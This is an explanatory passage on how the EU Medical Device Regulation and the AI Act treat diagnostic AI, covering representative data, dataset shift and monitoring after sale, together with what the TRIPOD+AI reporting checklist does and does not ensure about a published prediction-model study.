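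In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence and surveillance after sale, and it puts most diagnostic software in classes that need an independent assessment. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI in such devices as high-risk. Its data rules bear on dataset shift, because training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, and hospitals must monitor them in use. Hospitals that control the input data must also ensure that those data are relevant and representative for the system's intended purpose. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028.

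Reporting guidelines affect what a hospital can learn from a published study. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of prediction models, researchers should describe where their data came from and how representative they are, identify differences between development and evaluation data, and report any recalibration. They should also report performance with confidence intervals and for key subgroups. The checklist covers what researchers disclose, so a study can follow it completely even if the model works badly or has not been tested outside one hospital.
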